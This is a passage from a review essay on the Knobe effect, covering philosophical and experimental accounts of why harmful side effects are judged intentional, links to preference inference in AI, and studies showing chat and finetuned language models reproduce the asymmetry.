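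Hindriks also answers Knobe's demand for one explanation of the whole pattern, with an argument that doesn't depend on his own theory being right. A single explanation is better only if the asymmetries have a common source, and Hindriks doubts that they do. Deciding probably works like acting intentionally, because people agree that the chairman decided to harm the environment and disagree that he decided to help it. With being in favor, advocating and desiring, people reject the statement about help but are roughly neutral about harm. Hindriks thinks this reflects only the chairman's indifference, not norms. Causation and freedom differ from both groups, since what a person caused doesn't depend on his frame of mind. For these, the reader's own view of right and wrong may well matter, as it seems to in the case of the professor's pen.

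His treatment of desire and favor is the least convincing part. A truly neutral chairman is no more in favor of harming the environment than of helping it, so the two ratings should be equal, but they were 2.6 and 3.8. The point about causation is more convincing. The professor's action was wrong even when it had a good result, so the badness of an effect can't explain that asymmetry. Knobe can say that both judgments involve comparing what happened with an alternative, but that gives them much less in common than a shared mechanism would.

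### Intentional as caused by what the agent wanted

Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, propose that people think someone did something intentionally to the extent that it depended causally on how much he wanted it to happen, or not to happen. The desire must also affect the outcome in the usual way, through a decision. If a king's advisers read his wishes from a sensor on his head and build a bridge without asking him, his desire caused the bridge, but he didn't build it intentionally.

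This definition depends almost entirely on what people count as a cause. When lightning starts a forest fire, people name the lightning and not the oxygen in the air, although the fire needed both. Quillien and German explain that people imagine other ways events could have gone and pick out the factor that the result varies with. They mostly imagine normal alternatives, so they can easily picture the forest without lightning but not without oxygen.

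Suppose the extra profit is worth +2 to the chairman on the earlier scale, and he starts the program if the profit plus his attitude to the side effect comes to more than zero. In both stories his attitude is 0, so the total is +2 and he starts it. In the harm story, the normal attitude of −3 would have made the total −1, and he would have refused, so the environment would not have been harmed. The damage therefore depended on how little he minded it. In the help story, the normal attitude of +3 would have made the total +5, and he would still have started the program, with the same benefit to the environment. Since the benefit didn't depend on his attitude, he didn't help intentionally.

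Quillien and German tested this by asking 198 people to rate, from 1 to 9, whether the chairman's not caring about the environment had *caused* it to be harmed or helped. The ratings averaged 7.23 for harm and 4.42 for help. The same people then rated whether he had acted intentionally, and those ratings averaged 7.26 for harm and 3.06 for help. The pattern fits their theory, but the gap is smaller for causation, and everyone answered the causation question first, which may have influenced the second answer. It also sounds strange to say that not caring about the environment caused it to be helped, whatever one thinks about intention. Quillien and German acknowledge that one could have predicted this result without their theory, because so many other judgments show a similar asymmetry.

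Most of their other experiments don't involve side effects. In the first, 195 people rated nineteen everyday sentences such as "Anne was sweating" and "Anne watered her new plants". One group rated how intentional each event was, and the other rated how much it depended on whether Anne wanted it. The two groups' average ratings for the sentences had a correlation of 0.96. In another experiment, Alice is driving to buy a gun to kill Bob when she runs over a pedestrian who happens to be him. On average, people rated this 2.76 out of 7 for intentionality and 3.48 for whether her desire caused his death. When she recognized him and sped up, the averages were 6.78 and 6.17.

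A third experiment showed that people can call an outcome intentional even when the agent had only a weak belief that he would succeed. In one of its stories, a gunman who thinks he forgot to load his rifle fires at his victim anyway and kills her. Across three such stories, people agreed only weakly that the agent believed he would succeed (2.24) but gave higher ratings for intentionality (4.64) and causation (4.88).

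The sharpest test, Study 5, concerns a committee of two that decides whether to give a professor new computers. Mr. A almost always votes yes and Mr. B almost always votes no, but today both vote yes. In one version the rules require both votes for approval, and in the other one vote is enough. If breaking a norm always made an act look more intentional, Mr. B should get higher ratings under both rules, because his yes vote is the unusual one. The causal account predicts that the ratings depend on the rule. To see why, suppose that on other occasions Mr. A votes yes 90% of the time and Mr. B 10%, independently of each other. The middle columns of the table give, for each man, the chance of approval if he votes no and if he votes yes. The last two give participants' actual average intentionality ratings, out of 7.

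| Rule | Chance of approval, A: no → yes | Chance of approval, B: no → yes | Rating for A | Rating for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must vote yes | 0 → 0.1 | 0 → 0.9 | 5.22 | 5.67 |
| One yes is enough | 0.1 → 1 | 0.9 → 1 | 5.39 | 4.83 |

When the rules require both votes, approval depends mainly on Mr. B, because Mr. A's yes is almost certain. When one vote is enough, Mr. A usually provides it, so Mr. B's vote makes little difference. The ratings reversed as predicted. Under both rules, people thought Mr. B's vote revealed more about what mattered to him, so an inference about his attitude can't explain the reversal.

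The differences are only about half a point, and Quillien and German excluded roughly a third of the participants for failing checks. A bigger limitation is that both men vote for the outcome they bring about, and the norm is one man's habit. Study 5 shows that causal structure affects judgments of intention, but it doesn't show that it does so when people read about the chairman.

Quillien and German also point out that their definition is simple only for a mind that already understands other minds and causes. They expected the concept to be very difficult to teach to an artificial intelligence that started without either kind of understanding.

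### Luck

According to Cova's review, an account of intentional action must explain luck as well as side effects. In experiments by Knobe, 79% of people said that an expert marksman hit a bull's-eye intentionally, but only 28% said so of an unskilled shooter whose hand slipped. When the shooter instead killed his aunt for her money, the figures were 95% and 76%, so lack of skill mattered much less when the result was a murder. Pettit and Knobe's scale doesn't include skill, so it doesn't explain this difference.

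Quillien's *Luck and intentional action* (2026) extended the causal account to such cases. A poor marksman wants to hit the target in nearly every alternative that people imagine, but he misses in most of them, so his desire looks like a weak cause of the hit. When 198 people rated all four marksman stories, their ratings of causation followed the same pattern as their ratings of intentionality, and skill affected both ratings less when the shot was a murder.

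Another experiment used a puzzle about means and ends. Joan, hoping to kill Bill, pulls a lever that fires an arrow down one of ten paths at random. Bill is on path eight, the arrow goes down path eight, and he dies. People strongly agreed that she killed him intentionally (6.01 out of 7) but not that she intentionally sent the arrow down path eight (2.62), although he died only because it went that way. Causation ratings showed a similar split, with 5.39 for the death and 2.68 for the path. Joan wouldn't have pulled the lever if she hadn't wanted Bill dead, but she might still have pulled it and hit path eight if she had wanted the arrow to go down path three.

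In the third experiment, Liz wants a green gumball and presses a button. Usually the machine draws from a container of mostly green gumballs, but sometimes it malfunctions and draws from a mostly purple one. She gets a green gumball either way. The average intentionality rating was 4.65 when the machine worked and 3.14 when it malfunctioned, and the difference was larger when Liz knew what the buttons did than when she had picked one at random. Causation ratings again followed the same pattern. What happened inside the machine after Liz pressed the button can't have changed her mental state, so the result counts against the strict version of Hindriks's principle, on which only the agent's mental states matter.

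Across the twelve combinations of conditions in these experiments, average causation and intentionality ratings had a correlation of 0.98. Quillien cautions that the evidence is mostly correlational, and his analyses suggest that causal judgment accounts for only about half of the effect of luck. In a harmless version of the means-and-ends puzzle, where a contestant needs to draw a green ball to win a car, intentionality ratings differed slightly between drawing the ball and winning the car, but causation ratings didn't. Causal judgment also doesn't fully explain the case of the unskilled murderer. His immoral desire should make people see it as a stronger cause, while his luck should make them see it as a weaker one, and Quillien and German admit that current models can't predict which influence should be stronger.

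### A moral concept or a sensitivity to what is normal

Some accounts hold that the concept of intentional action contains a moral element, while others hold that it is a non-moral concept whose use depends on what people consider normal. Knobe's 2006 rule is a clear example of the first kind, since it mentions good and bad results. Quillien and German's definition is of the second kind. It mentions only wanting and causing, and morality affects how people apply it because they tend to imagine agents with decent attitudes. Pettit and Knobe's mechanism could fit either kind, depending on whether the expected attitude has to be a moral one.

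If the concept contains a moral element, the asymmetry should depend on readers' own judgments of good and bad. It should vanish when neither result is morally better, and changing what is merely usual should make no difference. If the concept is only sensitive to what is normal, any expectation can produce an asymmetry, and changing the causal structure can reverse it even when everyone's moral views stay the same. On either view, people who see nothing wrong with harming the environment should be less inclined to call the harm intentional. Knobe cites a study that found this effect, but the result is consistent with both views.

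The lost sales, the Nazi law and the committee all support the view that judgments of intention are sensitive to what is normal. None of them shows that morality is absent from the chairman cases, where the expected attitude is a moral one. Knobe could accept the causal definition and say that choosing which alternatives to consider is part of competence with the concept, so there is no underlying judgment free of morality. Whether this is a real disagreement depends on whether the concept includes the thinking that supplies the alternatives.

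Cova draws that line at the meaning of words. In his example, ten children are in a school when a fire breaks out, and five of them die. Most people say that many children died but deny that many survived, although the numbers are equal. Their values affect how they use "many", but nobody would conclude that their values affect how they count. "Intentionally" could work in the same way, with people applying a moral standard when they use the word but understanding what the chairman thinks and wants in a non-moral way. Cova cites evidence that people who read about the harmful chairman don't expect him to harm the environment for its own sake any more than people who read about the helpful one do, even though they are more willing to say that he desired the harm.

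A variation on the chairman story would test the claims against each other more directly. Suppose the profit were worth +10, or the company would go bankrupt without the program, so that even a chairman who hated pollution would have approved it. The damage is as bad as before, and the chairman is still indifferent. Knobe's 2006 rule and Pettit and Knobe's scale both predict that people will call the harm intentional as often as they do in the original story. The causal definition predicts that fewer people will, because a normal attitude would no longer have prevented the harm.

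Machery's trolley story hints at the answer. Most people who hate the thought of killing a workman would presumably still divert the trolley to save five others, so the workman's death depends little on the attitude of the man at the switch. Readers were less inclined to call the death intentional than the harm the chairman caused, but they weren't told how the man felt about the death and may have thought he was sorry.

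## Can evidence separate competence from error?

Two researchers could agree about every rating in the chairman experiments and still disagree about whether people are making a mistake. One might think a reader's sense that the damage is bad is part of the concept of intentional action, while the other thinks it interferes with applying the concept. To settle the disagreement, they would need an account of what it takes to understand the concept.

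Machery argues that nobody can yet separate competence from error, because philosophers have incompatible accounts of what it is to have a concept. Ned Block thinks every judgment a person is inclined to make with a concept helps determine which concept it is. Christopher Peacocke thinks only some judgments do. To have the concept of a square, for instance, people must be disposed to agree that something is square when they see it clearly and trust their eyes. Jerry Fodor thinks no judgments do, because having a concept depends on a lawful connection to the things it refers to, not on how a person uses it.

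The same finding has different implications for competence on each account. If Adams and Steadman are right that people call the harm intentional only to avoid excusing the chairman, that answer is still part of people's competence on Block's account, but probably not on Peacocke's. If Adams and Steadman are wrong and people mean what they say, the answers may be evidence about competence on Peacocke's account, but not on Fodor's, because on his account no pattern of use is part of having the concept.

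Machery considers the reply that the people in this dispute could agree that, say, a judgment caused by emotion doesn't reflect competence. He answers that it is unclear whether they do agree, and that they might agree on something false. Even if they all accepted Peacocke's account and it was correct, they would still need to know which judgments are part of having the concept of intentional action. Philosophers have no list of such judgments for any concept, except perhaps a few logical ones like "and".

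Both sides of the debate assume that people can misapply a concept and that their use of it is evidence about what they grasp, so it would be natural for them to share something like Peacocke's account. The most serious problem is that this account leaves open whether grasping the concept of intentional action requires accepting that knowingly causing something bad is enough to make it intentional.

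### Replies to Machery

Machery accepts that experiments can still show whether anger or a wish to blame produces the asymmetry, even if researchers don't decide whether that would make it an error. He recommends that they concentrate on finding the cause.

People also recognize many errors without a theory of concepts, as when they work through Chomsky's nested sentence and stop rejecting it. Someone who thought the mayor wanted his city to be ugly would presumably change their answer after rereading the story. These cases suggest treating an answer as an error if people give it up when they notice something they had missed. Most people's answers about the chairman don't look like errors by this test, since people still call the harm intentional and the help unintentional when they read the two stories together. But the test isn't neutral, because a persuasive philosopher might talk people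 out of a correct answer.

Linguists also study how children acquire an ability and what happens when it is impaired. Iijima and Ota (2014), in *How (not) to draw philosophical implications from the cognitive nature of concepts*, think this method could eventually settle whether the Knobe effect reflects competence. They report that children show the effect by age four, as soon as they understand what it means not to care about a bad side effect. This suggests the asymmetry develops along with the concept.

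Evidence from autism, by contrast, suggests that the Knobe effect comes from a rule of thumb rather than from the core ability to understand other minds. Iijima and Ota assume that autistic adults without intellectual or language disabilities are impaired in that core ability and compensate with rules of thumb. If the effect came from the core ability, these adults should not show it, but a study Iijima and Ota cite found that they do.

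Neither argument is very strong. A bias, like a competence, can appear early in childhood. The argument from autism depends on knowing which ability autistic adults used to answer, which their answers don't show. Hernández-Conde and Vicente's comparison has the same limitation.

### Three concepts that fit the same answers

Most people say that the chairman who causes harm does so intentionally and that the chairman who helps does not. At least three concepts of intentional action fit this pattern, so even if researchers agreed that most people make a mistake about the chairmen, they couldn't tell from the answers which one was mistaken.

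| What the concept requires for a foreseen effect | Correct answer: harm | Correct answer: help | Mistake most people make |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent aimed at it | No | No | They apply the concept to the harm when they shouldn't |
| The agent knew about it | Yes | Yes | They fail to apply it to the help when they should |
| The agent aimed at it, or it was bad and he knew about it | Yes | No | None |

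People often make mistakes in both directions with other concepts. Yoo points out in *Folk Psychology and Moral Evaluation* that people apply concepts where they shouldn't and fail to apply them where they should. One of Yoo's examples is "ironic", which people often use for an amusing coincidence.

A developer who wants to correct the effect therefore has to choose among these concepts first. If the asymmetric concept is right, only the minority's answers need correcting.

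A low error rate is a poor argument for the asymmetric concept, because a concept that simply copies the majority's answer to each question will always have the lowest error rate. If the concept requires an aim, 82% of the harm answers and 23% of the help answers in Knobe's first experiment were wrong, an average of about 53%. If knowledge is enough, 18% and 77% were wrong, an average of about 48%. On the asymmetric concept, which counts the harm but not the help as intentional, 18% and 23% were wrong, an average of about 21%.

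People might also differ in which concept of intentional action they have. Yoo distinguishes a "robust" concept, which requires knowledge, motivation and control, from a "thin" one, which requires only knowledge and control. People who call the harm intentional may have the thin concept, while the others have the robust one. But someone with the thin concept should also call a helpful side effect intentional, and few people call both intentional. Yoo's other suggestion, that everyone normally uses the robust concept but many people switch to the thin one when moral considerations arise, fits better. Whether that switch is part of their competence or a lapse from it is still undecided.

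### Why behavior doesn't divide into aims and mistakes

The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns what people want by watching what they do. Most methods assume that people choose what they think is best, apart from random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped this assumption and considered what we can learn from behavior alone about someone who may be irrational in unknown ways.

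They describe a person with three mathematical objects. The *policy*, π, gives the person's action in every possible situation. The *reward function*, R, gives the value to that person of each action in each situation. The *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's rationality and all their biases. A planner and a reward function together explain the person's behavior if

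p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. Their proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Someone who buys coffee every morning may like coffee and plan well, or may hate it and plan so badly that they keep buying it. Watching them for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what they would do in every situation.

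The theorem is about rewards, but the same reasoning applies to concepts. Let C be a concept, which gives the correct answer to each story, and let q be the process that turns correct answers into the ones people give. C and q together explain people's answers if q(C) = π, where π is now yes to harm and no to help. If the concept requires an aim, q reverses the correct answer about harm. If knowledge is enough, q reverses the correct answer about help. If the concept is asymmetric, so that harming is intentional and helping is not, q changes nothing. In a fourth possibility, helping is intentional, harming is not, and q reverses both answers. Nobody believes this, but people's answers don't rule it out.

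### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore considered whether simplicity could identify the right pair. They measured a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

Some of the simplest pairs are useless. In one, the person values nothing and the planner is just a record of what they do. In another, the person values doing exactly what they do, so they are perfectly rational. Worse, every pair has an opposite that is almost as simple. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Adding two minus signs hardly lengthens a program, so simplicity barely distinguishes someone who pursues a goal well from someone who wants the opposite and consistently acts against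 what they want.

A weaker part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is their conjecture that the pair most people would find reasonable is far from the simplest, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For instance, it would need to specify why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But human behavior is complicated too, and a complicated pair might still be the shortest way to generate it. Armstrong and Mindermann give only informal reasons to think otherwise. The result about opposite pairs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

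In the chairman cases, it is easy to see why simplicity is so little help. Here are three descriptions of how people judge an effect that the agent foresees:

- The concept requires that he aimed at the effect, but people also say yes if it is bad.
- The concept requires only that he foresaw the effect, but people say no if he didn't aim at it and it isn't bad.
- The concept requires that he aimed at the effect or that it is bad, and people apply it correctly.

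These descriptions give the same answer in every case, and each has to mention badness once. Putting badness in the concept instead of the process shortens the description by a few words at most, which is a weak reason to conclude that nobody is making a mistake. More data wouldn't necessarily help. For example, fewer people call the damage intentional when the chairman regrets it, so each description needs a condition about regret, but that condition can also go in either the concept or the process.

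### Looking inside the process

Besides behavior, the way someone reaches a decision can be evidence of what they want, as an example from Armstrong and Mindermann shows. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one unlikely hand would beat it, but Bob has been playing as if he has it. Alice stays in. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be relying on his confident manner. Her decision is the same either way, but her reasoning differs. If she estimates her chances from the cards and stays in when they are good, she wants the money. If she estimates them from Bob's behavior and stays in when they are bad, she wants to flatter him.

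This works only if the observer knows which part of the procedure stands for the cards and which for Bob's behavior. Brain research on the Knobe effect has the same problem. If researchers found that a signal of badness reaches the judgment by a separate pathway, they would still need the theory that Machery says is missing to decide whether that pathway is part of the concept or interferes with it.

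People constantly distinguish others' aims from their mistakes, and they often agree about which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation alone. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a hopeful scenario in which a few labeled examples of biases and preferences would let an algorithm make sense of everything else people have written about them. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Armstrong thinks, for instance, that the tendency for an irrelevant number to affect what people will pay is formally very close to a matter of taste.

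### Inferring preferences by assuming a bias

Researchers can make progress if they already know what a bias looks like. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) assumed that people may have false beliefs and may discount the future hyperbolically. In one version of hyperbolic discounting, a reward that arrives after *d* days is worth 1/(1 + *d*) of its immediate value. Someone who discounts this way prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to them now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because these are worth about $3.44 and $3.23 to them now. On the thirtieth day, they change their mind and prefer the $100.

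In one example from Evans and colleagues, a woman sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and ends up eating donuts. A program that assumes she is rational apart from random slips would conclude that she prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' program can instead infer that she prefers the café but failed to foresee the temptation and gave in. In another example, someone chooses donuts twice and the café once, and the program still gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café. Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people similar paths, along with earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, and the participants too rated temptation as the most plausible explanation.

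These results don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because Evans and colleagues supplied the missing assumption themselves. Their assumption was reasonable, since people often regret giving in to temptation and sometimes take a longer route to avoid it. A comparable assumption is much harder to find for the chairman cases, because most people don't seem to regret their answers. Evans and colleagues could also check their program against the judgments of ordinary people, on the grounds that people are good at working out what others want. The same check wouldn't settle the chairman cases, because the ordinary judgments are what is in dispute.

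Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained neural networks to imitate the planning of simulated agents with various biases. Because of the theorem, they still had to assume that an agent plans in the same way on similar tasks, and either that the agent is close to optimal or that its rewards on some of the tasks are known. Learning the bias sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the networks planned imprecisely, which reduced accuracy more than learning the bias improved it.

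Both alternatives could be applied to the chairman cases. Assuming that people are close to optimal favors the asymmetric concept from the start, because it treats most of their answers as right. Using tasks with known rewards is more promising, because the three concepts agree about some cases. None of them counts an effect as intentional if the agent neither wanted nor foresaw it. Researchers could therefore test whether people call harmful accidents intentional more often than helpful ones. If they do, that is an error whichever concept is right, and its size would indicate how strongly badness distorts judgment. To apply this estimate to the chairman, researchers would have to assume that badness distorts judgments about foreseen effects to the same degree, but it might distort them more because those cases are less clear.

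Recent work still needs assumptions, but it uses different ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the observed person starts out making poor choices and improves with practice. It proves that an algorithm is guaranteed to learn the person's preferences under some versions of this assumption, and that no such guarantee is possible under others. This approach might help with the chairman cases if people's answers converged as they judged more stories.

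*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies the idea to the human ratings used in finetuning. The standard model of these ratings includes a number, β, for how reliably people choose the better answer. The paper proposes lowering β where a bias is likely, so that those ratings count for less. In the chairman cases, the developer would have to choose among the three concepts to decide whether to lower β for the harm story or the help story.

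The wrong choice might be hard to notice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a model with false assumptions can fit people's behavior perfectly and still get their rewards wrong. Its predictions may then fail when circumstances change, although some still hold. A developer who only wants to predict how people will answer familiar kinds of stories doesn't need to separate the concept from the error.

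### What experiments can contribute

According to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in another with differently scaled rewards. Judging by its title, the paper's remedy is intervention. Most of the evidence about the chairman already comes from experiments in which researchers changed the story, people's mood or the time they had to think.

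Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies even to experimental evidence, because a person's policy includes what they would do in any experiment. Experiments become informative when researchers can also safely assume that a manipulation doesn't change people's concept of intentional action. That assumption is safe for anger left over from a writing task, but less so for extra time to think. Where it is safe, evidence can count against particular theories of error, but it can't show by itself which answer is correct.

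In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, many people eat donuts but wouldn't approve of a plan to eat them every day, and this difference is a clue to their biases. To apply this to the chairman cases, researchers could ask people which answers they would want a careful judge to give. If most people wanted the judge to give the same answer about both chairmen, that would be some evidence of a bias, and the answer they chose would suggest which of their original answers was mistaken. Martin acknowledges that researchers would still need to label some examples of bias.

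However, what people approve of may depend on which argument they heard last. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling puzzle. Some people changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers.

### Competence and correctness

Iijima and Ota argue that even if a future theory of concepts showed that the asymmetry belongs to people's competence, it wouldn't follow that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. On their view, competence is a fact about how a mind normally works, and normal working doesn't guarantee truth. People with healthy eyes, for example, see two equal lines as unequal when the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Inferring that a judgment is rational because it reflects competence requires the further premise that such judgments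 tend to be true, and that premise doesn't come from psychology. For the same reason, showing that the asymmetry was a performance error wouldn't prove that people's judgment about the chairman was false.

The comparison with eyesight is limited because a ruler can show that the lines are equal, but there is no obvious equivalent for "intentionally". Yoo thinks that people's mistakes shouldn't affect a philosophical analysis of intentional action, just as biologists wouldn't consult people who believe that whales are fish. But Yoo also concedes that ordinary psychological concepts, unlike whales, are made up of the practices of the people who use them. If the word means whatever competent speakers use it to mean, competence and correctness are much closer than they are in eyesight. Iijima and Ota allow for something like this when they suggest that the concept may exist to serve social life,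 so that socially accepted norms about its use should count. Such norms come from outside psychology, as their argument requires.

A correct judgment about intention may also be a poor guide to blame. Yoo describes two of Steven Sverdlik's stories. In one, a man mows his lawn on a weekend morning, regretting that the noise will wake his neighbors. Of the people who read it, 77% blamed him for waking them, but only 24% said he did so intentionally. In the other, a dentist regrets the pain an operation will cause and does what she can to reduce it. Only 26% blamed her for the pain, but 41% said she caused it intentionally. If blame followed these judgments of intention, the dentist would be more to blame, yet readers were far more likely to blame the man. Some of them may have meant only that he caused the noise, since "blame" can mean that too.

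### When a mistaken judgment is useful

A judgment can also be worth making even if it is often wrong. Error management theory, which comes from evolutionary psychology, deals with decisions in which one kind of mistake is worse than the other. The psychologist Cory Clark has applied it to blame. Her hypothesis, as Oda (2023) explains it in *Is the Knobe Effect due to Error Management?*, is that failing to blame someone whom blame would have deterred is a worse mistake than blaming someone whom it wouldn't. If so, we would expect people to be quicker to assume that an agent was responsible when the outcome is harmful.

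A little algebra shows why. Let *x* be the probability that blame would deter the agent, *M* the cost of failing to blame someone it would deter, and *W* the cost of blaming someone it wouldn't. Blaming has an average cost of (1 − *x*)*W* and not blaming has an average cost of *xM*, so blaming is cheaper when

*x* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If mistakenly blaming someone and mistakenly not blaming them are equally harmful, blaming is the better choice when *x*, the chance that blame will deter the person, is above 50%. If failing to blame is nine times as harmful, blaming is the better choice when *x* is above 10%, but blame won't deter most of the people near that threshold.

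This could explain why people would call harmful side effects intentional even if the concept of intentional action required aiming at the effect. But the same costs could have shaped the concept itself, as Knobe's 2006 account would suggest. Calling the harm intentional would then be both useful and correct. Evidence for the hypothesis would therefore support the view that the asymmetry is useful, but wouldn't show whether it is a mistake.

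Oda tested a version of the hypothesis in which overlooking that someone acted intentionally is a more serious mistake when the harm is greater. He used Knobe's story about the lieutenant, with a squad of ten soldiers. In the help version, the soldiers move out of the line of fire and nobody dies. In the three harm versions, they move into it and none, five or all ten of them die. Oda analyzed answers from 258 Japanese adults who passed a comprehension check.

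| Version | Median intentionality (0–8) | Median praise or blame (0–8) |
|---|---|---|
| Help, no deaths | 5 | Not reported |
| Harm, no deaths | 7 | 6 |
| Harm, five deaths | 8 | 7 |
| Harm, ten deaths | 8 | 7 |

Intentionality ratings didn't differ reliably among the three harm versions, in which zero, five or ten soldiers died. Blame was higher when soldiers died than when none did, but no higher for ten deaths than for five. The asymmetry also appeared when nobody died in either story, which suggests that people respond to what the lieutenant expected and not only to what happened.

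This is weak evidence against error management. Between 48% and 59% of the people who read each harm version gave the highest possible rating, so there was little room for deaths to raise the ratings. The lieutenant and the sergeant also have the same conversation in all three harm versions. The lieutenant hears that some of the men will surely be killed and sends them anyway, so he is equally dangerous however many survive. Oda makes the related point that the harm an agent might do in the future should matter more than the harm he has already done, and suggests testing whether people see more intention when the agent will go on making decisions.

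## What language models do with harmful and helpful side effects

Unlike with a person, researchers can ask a language model the same question hundreds of times without it remembering earlier answers, compare it with a copy from an earlier stage of training, and replace part of its processing halfway through an answer. The earlier copies are especially useful here because they could show whether a model acquires the asymmetry from ordinary text or from finetuning.

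### Chat models on the chairman cases

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, gave the chairman cases to four chat models and collected 100 responses from each. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 answered every time that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally in one case and did not help it intentionally in the other. In Knobe's original experiment, about a fifth of the people gave the less common answer to each story. Llama 2 showed the same asymmetry as the other models, but less consistently. Almeida and colleagues connect the models' uniformity with earlier work in which a model answered contested moral and political questions almost as uniformly as people answer "what is two plus two?"

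Each model rated the chairman's blame or praise before it answered the question about intention. Claude 2.1's ratings differed much less between the two stories than people's did, but its answers about intention differed completely, so the size of the asymmetry didn't match the difference in its ratings. On the pragmatic account, models call the harm intentional only because "no" would sound like an excuse. If so, rating blame first should weaken that pressure, as it should have for the people in Sytsma and colleagues' third study, but three of the models still answered yes every time.

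Models match people less well on some other such stories. Almeida and colleagues cite *MoCa* (2023) as evidence that models and people respond differently to stories about causation and moral responsibility.

The asymmetry persists in newer models. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, rebuilt twelve classic experiments, including both of Knobe's from the Manhattan park, to run on models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. They scored each model by how probable it is that its answers and the human answers support the same conclusion. If π_h is the probability that the effect exists given the human data, and π_m is the same probability given the model's data, the basic score is

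π_h π_m + (1 − π_h)(1 − π_m)

For a well-established effect, π_h is close to 1, so the score is close to π_m. The average score over all twelve experiments was only 0.397, but four of the models averaged 0.968 on Knobe's experiments. These four reliably showed an asymmetry in the human direction, though the score does not measure whether it was as large as the human one. A model that gives the same pair of answers every time, as GPT-4 did in 2023, can also score close to 1.

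The chairman story is famous, and a model may have seen hundreds of papers about it during pretraining. Liu and colleagues therefore reworded the stories, which lowered the score to 0.924. In another version, they replaced the names of people and places with generic descriptions, which lowered it to 0.916. They also asked two models where the material came from. DeepSeek V3.2 identified the source in every run and GPT-OSS-120b in only 5% of runs, but both reproduced the effect almost perfectly. So a model can show the asymmetry without being able to name the study. It could still have learned the usual answers from discussions of the case, since the rewritten stories kept the same plot.

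### Before and after finetuning

All of these models had already been finetuned. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) compares pretrained and finetuned versions of the same models to find out what finetuning contributes. It cites *Moral asymmetries in LLMs* (Slobodenyuk, 2024) as an earlier sign that models judge good and bad cases differently, but notes that direct tests of the Knobe effect were scarce.

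The 80 stories come from Ngo and colleagues. Half describe harmful side effects and half describe helpful ones. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring how it affects them. The models answer whether Bill intentionally caused the babies' deaths with a number from 0 to 10. Each model rated every story 283 times, with some randomness in its word choice so that the ratings could vary. The table gives the rating gaps. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

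| Model | Gap when pretrained | Gap when finetuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.09 | 3.08 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

Every pretrained model had a gap close to zero, and every finetuned model rated harmful side effects as clearly more intentional than helpful ones. Raimondi and colleagues compare the models with people, who had a gap of 3.15. The finetuned Llama and Mistral models have about half that gap, and the largest Gemma has almost twice that gap. But the human figure comes from 22 people who judged only 20 of the 80 stories. In Starita and colleagues' study, healthy adults who also judged 20 stories on a scale from 0 to 10 had a gap of 2.51.

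Raimondi and colleagues suggest that finetuning has a larger effect in larger models. The Gemma results fit this, but the Llama results don't, since the 8-billion-parameter model had a slightly smaller gap than the 1-billion-parameter one. The models are also small by 2026 standards.

The difference between the pretrained and finetuned versions is much too large to be random variation between runs. However, as Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge, 283 runs of one model are not equivalent to 283 people. More runs give a more precise average for these 80 stories, but they can't show that the model would treat new stories the same way. Raimondi and colleagues also kept the wording of the prompt the same throughout, because small changes of wording affect people's moral judgments and they wanted to compare models with people. This is a weakness in a test of models, since Oh and Demberg (2025),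 in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to alter models' moral judgments.

### What a gap near zero means in a pretrained model

Raimondi and colleagues call the pretrained models "unbiased" and conclude that finetuning is the main source of the effect. That conclusion requires the pretrained models to have judged the stories and found no difference between harm and help, but they may not have judged the stories.

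After a prompt that asks for a number from 0 to 10 and ends with "Answer:", a pretrained model may produce whatever number is common in that kind of document, largely regardless of what Bill did. If it picked numbers at random, its averages for harm and help would both be about 5 and the gap would be about zero. The averages that Raimondi and colleagues report for pretrained models somewhat resemble this pattern: 3.63 for harm and 3.68 for help in the smallest Llama, 3.56 and 3.65 in the smallest Gemma, and 4.83 and 4.44 in the largest Gemma.

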